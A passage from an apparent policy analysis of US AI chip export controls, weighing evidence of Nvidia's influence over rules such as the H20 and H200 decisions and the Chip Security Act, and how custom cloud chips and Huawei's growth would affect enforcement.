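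296 × 8 = 2,368.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned to get around the limits "the very next day", but the H20 stayed on sale for more than a year. Nvidia had made two rules partly ineffective without persuading anybody. A company did not need to dominate the market to do this, since AMD also designed a version of its accelerator for China, the MI308. But dominance probably made redesigning chips more worthwhile, because a special version for one country is profitable only if it sells in large numbers.

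The H20 ban was different because the government wrote directly to Nvidia about that chip, so Nvidia could not design around it. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia said officials had promised it licences, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, tied the change to a deal with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October.

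The H200 followed the same course on a larger scale. It is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure BIS uses. The January 2026 rule capped exporters' H200 shipments to China at half the number they sold in the United States. Licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000, and the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the sales would have been worth about $26 billion and the government's 25% share about $6.6 billion. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

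Permission to sell chips in China does little for Nvidia if the Chinese government would rather its companies bought domestic ones. But that preference is not evidence against the claim that Nvidia has a veto in Washington, since the choice was Beijing's.

### When other companies disagreed

Nvidia's critics would have the strongest evidence if Nvidia had prevailed over companies of similar size. The Diffusion Rule is a poor example because Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out computing power abroad, also opposed it. Its caps would have limited where they could build data centers. Anthropic, a large buyer of computing power, supported the rule and asked the government to tighten parts of it, but it is much smaller than Nvidia, Microsoft or Oracle.

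The GAIN AI Act, backed by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, is a better example. According to Mondaq, the provision the Senate passed on 9 October 2025 would have required companies seeking a licence to export advanced chips to certify that American customers had priority. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supported the bill, which would have put them ahead of foreign buyers for the best chips, then in short supply. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist.

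Negotiators dropped the provision that December, so Nvidia prevailed over Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers. This doesn't show that a dominant chip vendor has more political influence than large cloud companies, because White House officials sided with Nvidia and a president can threaten to veto a defence bill. Microsoft and Amazon may also have cared less, since the provision might have given them an advantage but would have taken away Nvidia's control over whom it sold to first.

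Part of the idea came back within weeks, when the January 2026 rule on the H200 required exporters to certify that sales to China would not leave American buyers short. Huang's written testimony in December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), lists among his principles that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The GAIN AI Act would have put something close to that into law, so Nvidia presumably objected more to the legal duty than to the aim.

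AMD accounts for about 4% of new AI computing power, so it has far less leverage than Nvidia. Yet the government restricted AMD's MI308 in the same month as Nvidia's H20, promised AMD licences in the same week and asked for the same 15%. This similar treatment may mean that dominance had little to do with the decision. But Olson's theory predicts the same pattern if Nvidia did cause the reversal, because a small company benefits from a large one's lobbying without contributing to it. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case where Nvidia and AMD wanted opposite things, and the table contains none.

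### Why a win proves less than a loss

Nvidia later disclosed that on 9 April 2025 the government had told it that the H20 would need a licence. The same day, NPR reported that the White House had backed away from restricting the chip after Huang attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's Florida estate. The dinner had evidently not settled the matter. If the requirement had come a few months later, many people would have kept citing the dinner as proof of Nvidia's influence.

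Some rough arithmetic shows how little a win can prove. Suppose that with a veto, Nvidia would get its way 90% of the time. Without one, it might still get its way 80% of the time under Trump, because many of his officials wanted to sell more American chips anyway. Each win then multiplies the odds that a veto exists by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and each loss multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. The table has four wins and one loss under Trump, so

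1.125⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.8.

On these assumptions, the record makes a veto slightly less likely. If Nvidia would have got its way only half the time without a veto, the same record roughly doubles the odds of one (1.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 2.1). The percentages are invented and the decisions were not independent, but the calculation shows why people can disagree about what the record means. Nvidia's wins are fairly persuasive evidence of a veto to someone who thinks Trump's officials were undecided, but almost no evidence to someone who thinks they were always going to loosen the rules.

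Drafts, meeting notes and messages from inside the government would be better evidence, because they would show what officials intended before they heard from Nvidia. Some of these records may be gone, because Huang told House leaders on 1 December that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps, including messages with the president, and would now preserve it, WXXI News reports. He also said the White House had solicited the $25 million donation for Trump's ballroom. That makes the relationship harder to classify, because a government that asks a company for money might be the side with the leverage.

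Because the table lists only rules that somebody proposed, it also leaves out any rule that officials never drafted because they expected Nvidia to fight it. This omission could hide a good deal of influence. Political scientists have worried about this problem since Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that keeping an issue off the agenda is itself a form of power. Counting wins and losses also misses cases where a bill survives in a weaker form.

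### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act changed substantially as it moved through Congress. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill would require chipmakers to build location verification into their chips before selling them abroad.

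As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. Within a year, the Secretary would also have had to study stronger measures, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and to modify illegally acquired chips. Commerce would then have had to require any measure it judged appropriate.

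By 15 July the sponsors were circulating a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). It doubled the first deadline to a year and dropped the studies of workload checks and of ways to modify smuggled chips. It listed several acceptable kinds of safeguard, including timing checks by a trusted server, periodic audits at the customer's site, and certificates from an American company that it still controlled all its chips. Under the draft, nothing in the act would direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

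The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft from the end of August, required only a mechanism that "permits location verification". By March 2026 the committee version no longer required location as such, but reliable verification, to the maximum extent practicable, of whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), describes the safeguards in this version as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers".

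| Version | First deadline | What the safeguard must do | Reports to the government | Stronger measures later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Verify location | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate |
| Committee, March 2026 | One year | Show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination | A rule must require reports when a safeguard cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require them |
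| Proposed amendment, June 2026 | One year | The same, as far as Commerce's own study recommends | A rule may require such reports | Commerce may require them |

Reports on whether the act mandates tracking therefore differ partly because they describe different texts. In December 2026 The Standard's report still said that the bill would require chipmakers to track their processors, while Infobae said that inspections or sworn statements would suffice. The June 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), supports Infobae's reading because it lets the Commerce Secretary require timing checks for some regions or companies and accept audits for others. It would not oblige the Secretary to require a location check that needed physical changes to the chip, and it lists firmware checks among the acceptable safeguards. The Commerce Department, which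 Nvidia is used to lobbying, would therefore decide whether to require tracking.

The same amendment would let the Secretary waive any of its requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and other export powers had not dealt with rival foreign chips. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. In one respect the amendment is stricter than the original bill, which required only licence holders to supply information for a government record of chips. The amendment extends that duty to anyone involved in the chips' design, manufacture, sale or distribution. As in the original, Commerce could still choose not to keep a record.

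In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, criticises the committee version for its loopholes and slow pace. The audits are "periodic", and a company that knows an inspector is coming can prepare. Rehman also calculates that the stronger safeguards could arrive about four years after the law, because Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to impose them.

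The change in the first deadline, from 180 days to a year, matters because AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year on Emberson's estimate. If computing power abroad grows at that rate, it would reach 1.8 times its starting level after 180 days and 3.3 times after a year. The extra months would let in new chips with about one and a half times the computing power that was abroad when the law passed, and none of those chips would need a safeguard on arrival.

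Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, extended the deadlines. That is plausible, but the drafts don't record who asked for what. Sponsors also soften bills to win colleagues' votes or to avoid mistakes, and six months is a short time to write a rule for products sold worldwide. The clause about kill switches appeared about three weeks before Nvidia's public campaign against them. Nvidia may have already argued against them privately, or the sponsors may have already agreed with Nvidia.

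In March 2026 the association objected that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but the sponsors had begun accepting audits and certificates eight months earlier, and neither of those is new or untested. The objection applies better to a timing check, but Representative Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do one. Infobae reports that he did not ask why Nvidia had not done so voluntarily. It also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September that signal-based checks were the cheapest option. If both accounts are right, the industry was publicly objecting to the least expensive way to comply.

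The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill despite the objection on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on The Lobby, a website that tracks legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that day, possibly because the committee voted on the measure more than once. The article also reported that the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder a week earlier had given the effort new urgency. Asianet Newsable reported that the House Select Committee on China linked the bill to its own report on DeepSeek, which concluded that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips.

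The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost Commerce about $12 million over five years, mostly for ten extra staff. It did not estimate what the safeguards would cost chipmakers, because under budget rules a condition attached to an export licence doesn't count as a mandate. The estimate therefore can't be used to judge the industry's complaint about expense.

The bill did not get a separate vote in the full House, and its supporters turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Senate's managers would add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop supplying China with chipmaking equipment. By November all three were in the Senate's version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher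 China export controls in defense bill*.

The AI Overwatch Act would probably worry Nvidia more than the Chip Security Act. Commerce can now allow or block advanced chip exports by itself. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say, making it harder for a future administration to repeat the H200 decision. Lau and colleagues report that a November version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. The White House added curbs on Chinese use of overseas data centres, although Nvidia had reportedly been among the strongest opponents of such curbs in Washington.

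Opponents argue that tighter rules will drive customers away. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, cites a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way. The comparison is reasonable for a rule that makes buying an American chip slow or uncertain, but less convincing for a safeguard that a buyer can satisfy with an audit.

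As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) lists the House's defence bill as already passed in mid-October, and negotiators have since been working on a common text. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries have also said they want chip restrictions in the final bill.

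In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, expects the defence bill to be signed with almost anything in it by Trump, who wants the military spending. The 65% estimate seems about right, if slightly cautious. The GAIN AI Act was in the Senate's bill at this stage a year earlier and still failed, but this time the leaders of both parties support the measures, and Nvidia has just spent three days explaining itself to Congress.

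### November 2026

November came closer to an experiment than anything in the table, because Nvidia had to manage without Jensen Huang for eleven days. According to a *New York Times* report of 29 October, American intelligence officials believe that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who was close to Jensen Huang, is a Chinese intelligence asset. The allegation bears on export policy because Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. He told senators he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government, according to The Korea Times.

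Huang resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. He was back by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Trump told CNBC that the board had been easy to convince once the share price started falling. Huang denies that the president put any pressure on the board.

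Trump's rescue of Huang protected Nvidia's leadership and share price but not its policy preferences, because the government was tightening its rules in the same weeks. The rescue is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the government depends too much on Nvidia to act against it. In mid-November, while Huang was out, Commerce issued its rule on remote access and on shipments to Southeast Asia, which Nvidia had warned in July could have "a material impact on our business". On 23 November, the day Huang's return became public, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List.

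The July warning shows that officials had been preparing the rule for months, and the White House had added its remote-access provisions to the AI Overwatch Act before Huang resigned. Both facts count against the idea that his personal access to Trump had been blocking the rule and that it came out because he was gone. The scandal may have hurried the rule along, or made it harder for anyone in the administration to argue for delay. Commerce issued an interim rule, which it can still change. If it quietly loosens the rule now that Huang is back, that would be better evidence of influence than most of the wins in the table.

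Steinhauser expects a trade in which Trump gets Huang back and lawmakers get more control over the chips. Nobody has announced such a deal, but Nvidia's behaviour fits it. On 30 November the company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds and signalled that it was open to government limits on exports to American adversaries. Three days later Huang told senators in writing that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully.

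Nvidia loses little revenue by accepting a ban on sales to Chinese data centres, because it earns almost nothing from them at the moment. Accepting limits on remote access costs it more, because that business goes through Nvidia's customers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

The elections gave Nvidia another reason to compromise. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and their leaders have promised to investigate the company and the administration. Foster also plans a tougher bill. A company expecting harsher laws in 2027 might well prefer to settle for the Chip Security Act in December, with its audits, its waiver and its one-year deadline. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has also been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

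## What changes if cloud companies' own chips take a larger share?

Most disputes over chip rules have involved Nvidia because it sells about nine in ten of the accelerators that cross borders. But Google's TPU already supplies roughly a quarter of the world's new AI computing power, and most TPUs stay in Google's data centers. If custom chips keep gaining share, officials will have to deal with several chip designers, most of which also run clouds or build AI models.

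### Who designs the custom chips, and who makes them

Cloud companies rarely design accelerators alone. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU plans into a physical design, is the largest of the specialists that do this work. Marvell, also American, is a smaller rival.

| Company | Custom chip | Outside design help | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Broadcom, and Marvell under a 2026 agreement | Google, its cloud customers and, since spring 2026, a few buyers with their own data centres |
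| Amazon | Trainium | Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip, according to analysts | Amazon and its cloud customers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Maia | Mostly in-house | Microsoft |
| Meta | MTIA | Broadcom | Meta |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Broadcom | OpenAI, to run models it has already trained |

Google's agreement with Marvell is the least certain entry because its source, Hart (2026), *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, comes from a small trade site. TSMC makes the chips of the first four companies, and press reports say it will make OpenAI's too. Anthropic is also putting together a chip team, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by iDNES.cz in *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*.

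Cloud companies build their own chips mainly to avoid paying Nvidia's margins. SemiAnalysis, cited by iDNES.cz, estimates that Amazon's third-generation Trainium costs $20,000 to $25,000, against $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia processor. Amazon's advantage shrinks to about 14% when the analysts include running costs and speed in real use. Switching also takes a lot of work. In 2025 Anthropic assigned dozens of developers, with help from Amazon's staff, to get more than a million Trainium chips running, and one software company gave up on switching even with Amazon's help. Nvidia's margins are high enough that it could erase a 14% advantage by cutting prices, so the shift to custom chips may not continue.

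### Chips that stay with their owner

When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, the chip doesn't pass through a server maker, distributor or reseller, so officials have no equivalent of Megaspeed to worry about. The chips sit in a limited number of large, guarded sites. Sending a TPU to a Google building in another country still counts as an export, but the exporter and the recipient are the same company, which BIS already knows well.

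Google was also tracking the location of its in-house AI chips and others across its data centres for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google did not respond to a request for comment. Ten months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking "potentially infeasible". But tracking is easier for Google than it would be for Nvidia, because Google owns the machines and the network they run on. Nvidia would be checking machines that belong to other people, some of whom might lie about where the machines are.

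The disadvantage is that Google designs and owns its chips, runs the cloud and trains its Gemini models on them. An Nvidia GPU usually passes between companies with different interests, and each sale or rental leaves records at both. If officials doubted what OpenAI said about a training run, they could ask Microsoft or Oracle how many GPUs it had rented and for how long. If they doubted what Google said about Gemini, they would have to ask a cloud division that shares a chief executive and lawyers with the people who trained the model.

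Counting chips from outside would not settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that range, 1.4 million, is more than a third of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had between them. A very large training run could fit easily inside it. Suppose Google set aside 1% of its TPUs, equivalent to 40,000 H100s, and each delivered 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak in the number format common in training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which President Biden's order required a notice, would take

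10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (40,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 6.25 million seconds, or about ten weeks.

An investigator could use Broadcom's invoices to estimate how many TPUs Google had received, but not to find out what Google did with them. Amazon is a little easier to check because Anthropic and OpenAI use so much of its Trainium capacity, and an investigator could compare their records with Amazon's.

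### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Until 2026 nearly everyone outside Google who used a TPU rented it from Google's cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google delivered the first systems to customers' own data centres between April and June, but did not name the customers. In October Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that sales of TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that he counted more than 100 significant TPU customers. These customers start out as users of Google's cloud, and he did not say how many had bought systems. Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten* notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has described the number of sales contracts as limited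 and expects most of the revenue in 2027.

Companies other than Google will soon rent out TPUs. Oracle plans to offer them in 2027 and would be the first cloud company besides Google to do so (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*). Crux AI, which the investment firm Blackstone and Google set up in May, plans to have 500 megawatts of TPU capacity running next year. Meta is close to leasing about 375 megawatts of that capacity for five years, but the deal was unsigned as of 3 December (Infobae, 2026, *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google*). OpenAI has said it plans to buy TPUs, and about $400 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments involve them, according to Parekh's industry commentary *AI* (2026).

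Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecasts that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Assuming each TPU draws 1.2 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 2027 figure is about 1.6 to 2.7 million chips, or roughly a fifth to a third of the 8 million or so that DIGITIMES expects Google to ship that year. Google would still keep most of its TPUs, but the number leaving its control would exceed the number of Trainium2 chips that Amazon has built.

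Cloud companies' chips that go to outside customers can have a complicated set of owners and users. In October four financial companies agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*). Anthropic also wants other companies to provide the buildings and power and run the data centres (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*). So Google might design a TPU that Broadcom sells, a finance company owns, Anthropic uses and a fifth company houses. If the chip went missing, officials would first have to work out which of the five to hold responsible.

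The lease also allows for a resale. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has agreed to cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes. If Anthropic owed $10 billion and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion, so it would have a strong reason to favor the highest bidder. Andrew Giudici of KBRA, a credit rating agency, thinks TPUs are riskier to lease out again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies can use them. That increases the risk for lenders, but it helps export control because smuggled TPUs are also harder to sell. The benefit to export control will shrink as more companies learn to run their models on TPUs.

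Amazon plans to start selling its Trainium chips late in 2027. It is testing them in data centres that it does not run, and plans to sell complete systems instead of individual chips, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says in Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) that a sale brings in revenue at once, but that a chip in Amazon's own cloud earns more in total because it is used for five or six years. As long as chips are scarce, Amazon therefore has a financial reason to keep many of them in its own data centres, where they are easiest to track.

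The customers who most want to own such systems may also be the least willing to accept remote checks. ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026) reports that in June Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's chip business, confirmed talks about selling the chips to third parties and pointed to growing demand outside the United States for computing power under local control. A government that buys its own chips to depend less on American companies probably won't want them reporting to a server in the United States.

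Google has begun to build the parts that a check would need. In November it announced the TPU 8tx, one of four TPU systems it introduced in a single year (Vahdat 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The system checks the identity and security settings of each accelerator, and TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes it as Google's first TPU for confidential computing. Google has not published some important details, and the system relies on AMD's processors for part of its security. Like Nvidia, Google built these parts to reassure cloud customers.

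### How fragmentation could weaken a voluntary control

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that each vendor adopts a voluntary location check with probability 0.6, that the vendors decide independently, and that a buyer who dislikes the check can move to any vendor without one. The check then stops a determined buyer only if every vendor adopts it. With one vendor the probability is 0.6. With two it is 0.6² = 0.36, and with five it is

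0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08.

On average, three of the five vendors adopt the check, so if they are the same size, an average of 60% of chips carry it, the same as with one vendor. Partial coverage has some use. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that location checks would let BIS separate the chips that were very likely not smuggled from those worth investigating. If 60% of a million exported chips passed a check, inspectors could focus on the other 400,000. But smugglers would buy from the two vendors without the check.

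The five-vendor figure is probably too low, because companies copy one another. If the vendors all followed the market leader half the time and decided independently the other half, the chance of full adoption would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.34. Some vendors have already cooperated on part of the problem. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that stores its identity and checks its firmware.

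Buyers also can't move as freely as the illustration assumes. Microsoft and Meta do not sell their accelerators, and Google says its first priority is its own AI work. A company that Nvidia turned away in 2026 could realistically try AMD, and by 2028 it might also try Google and Amazon, or whoever resells their systems. A rejected buyer can turn only to vendors that sell to outsiders, so custom chips weaken a voluntary check much more when their designers start selling them.

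If the law required every vendor to check where its chips are, no vendor would lose customers to a rival that skipped the check. The Chip Security Act would work this way. It also accepts site audits, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out would suit data centres with no outside connection. Nvidia could therefore use reply times to check location, while Amazon sent auditors to a government customer.

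Competition among vendors would then help only if it made a mandate easier to pass. Let *q* be the chance that Congress passes one. The chance that every vendor ends up with a check, by law or by choice, is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.6 with one vendor, and *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.08 with five.

If *q* is 0.3 when one vendor dominates, the first formula gives 0.72. Five vendors reach 0.72 only if *q* is about 0.7, so competition would have to make a mandate more than twice as likely. This overstates the disadvantage of competition, because voluntary checks tend to be weaker than legal ones. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, for example, has no published penalties. If a voluntary check is worth half as much as a legal one, the single vendor scores 0.51, and five vendors match it when *q* is about 0.49.

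### Would rivals weaken Nvidia's lobbying?

Rivals would oppose Nvidia in Washington only when a rule affected them differently.

| Rule | Effect on Nvidia | Effect on Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Covers most of its foreign sales | Covers few of their own chips so far, but also the Nvidia chips they install abroad |
| Priority for American chip buyers | Less control over whom it supplies first | Earlier access to Nvidia's chips |
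| Limits on Chinese customers renting chips abroad | Fewer sales to foreign clouds | Fewer rental customers |
| Reports on large training runs | Little direct effect | A duty to report on themselves |

Cloud companies will probably disagree with Nvidia over giving American buyers priority for chips, as Microsoft and Amazon reportedly did over the GAIN AI Act. They will probably side with Nvidia against limits on chip rentals. In January 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, publicly urged the Biden administration not to issue the forthcoming Diffusion Rule.

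Outside sales would also push Google and Amazon towards Nvidia's position on location checks. A company that keeps its chips for its own use loses little from strict export rules and might welcome rules that slow a competitor. Once it has billions of dollars of systems to sell in Malaysia or the Gulf, it has the same reasons as Nvidia to want quick licences and light checks. Google and Amazon are also still Nvidia's customers. In August, Hardwareluxx reports, Amazon and Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, so Amazon has a good reason to avoid a public quarrel with Nvidia.

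With more vendors, more engineers outside Nvidia would know what a chip can do. Google's reported chip tracking is an example, but the public learned of it from unnamed sources, and Google did not offer the information to help the Chip Security Act. The companies that have spoken up sell tracking technology. Six of them endorsed the bill in June 2026, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They would profit from the law, but officials could still test their claims.

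American carmakers' response to smog shows how competition can fail as a check on companies and how outsiders can restore that check. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing that no company would fit a device before the others were ready. The companies settled that year without admitting it. If the allegation was right, four competitors had acted like a single firm on pollution controls.

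Carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which under Californian law made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could have their own systems ready in time. The tracking firms behind the Chip Security Act are in a similar position to those independent manufacturers, since they gain from the rule and sell no chips that it would burden.

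Around the end of 1972, Honda showed that its new CVCC engine could meet the federal emissions standards for 1975 models, which Detroit's carmakers had called out of reach. The Environmental Protection Agency still delayed the standards by a year, partly because it feared the disruption if the big manufacturers could not comply. Honda had proved that the technology worked, but it could not have replaced General Motors' output. Officials today would face the same difficulty if AMD, with about 4% of new computing power, shipped chips with a working location check and Nvidia refused to do the same. Google would be a much more credible alternative if it had a 40% share and was willing to sell its chips.

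### What stays concentrated

Custom chips do little to diversify the earlier stages of the supply chain. Jassy told investors that all the makers of advanced chips rely on one supplier, evidently TSMC, which allocates each of them part of a limited output. DeSantis has said TSMC's capacity is one of the main obstacles to selling Trainium. A custom chip can therefore gain market share only as fast as TSMC gives its designer more capacity, partly by giving other customers less. Memory production is almost as concentrated, with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron making nearly all of the fast memory that accelerators need, whoever designs them.

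Broadcom would become more important if custom chips took a larger share, because it works on Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's. Officials could use its order books to see how many chips it had delivered to each company, much as they can use Nvidia's for GPUs. Google's agreement with Marvell may weaken Broadcom's position. Broadcom has less say than Nvidia over what the finished chips do, since its customers set the architecture and write much of the software. A government could start with Broadcom to count custom chips, but it would have to negotiate with each designer to build a control into them.

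## What changes if Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers take a larger share?

If Nvidia lost share to another American company, such as Google, Amazon or Broadcom, US officials would have to repeat their work with that company, but Congress could still bind them all with one statute. Huawei answers to the Chinese government, so it could ignore a US firmware mandate in its home market. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which limits what it can buy but does little to restrict what it sells in China.

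American law can apply to the use of Huawei's Ascend accelerators outside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian cloud company that does business in both countries could therefore break one government's law by obeying the other's.

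Concentrated chip supply also creates a chokepoint inside China, but one that Chinese officials can use. A few companies supply most of the domestic chips there, and officials already influence which chips the big internet companies buy and for what work.

### What Huawei and Cambricon produce

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the previous year as China's main source of AI computing power. Huawei took the lead partly because American controls on the H20 had interrupted Nvidia's official exports. The estimate uses rated speeds, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

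Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of 16 to 20 million H100 equivalents, so Chinese companies owned roughly 0.8 to 1 million. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling has reached the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American hyperscalers.

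Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and in December that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, planned to make 500,000 accelerators. Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on a combination of analysts' estimates and its Cambricon figures on the company's annual report.

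The plan Bloomberg reported looks about right when checked against Epoch AI's market shares. If the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the spring of 2026 amounted to about 1 million H100 equivalents and made up 25.4% of new computing power, the total was about 3.9 million, and Huawei's 3.2% share was about 126,000. A 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's rated computing power, so Huawei's share would be about 160,000 chips in three months, or a little over 600,000 a year.

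Huawei could probably sell many more chips than it makes. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters report, describes steep price rises over a few months.

| Chip | Earlier price per card | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 | over 110,000 yuan |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 | over 80,000 yuan |
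| Huawei Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026 | about 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July, by arithmetic | over 250,000 yuan |

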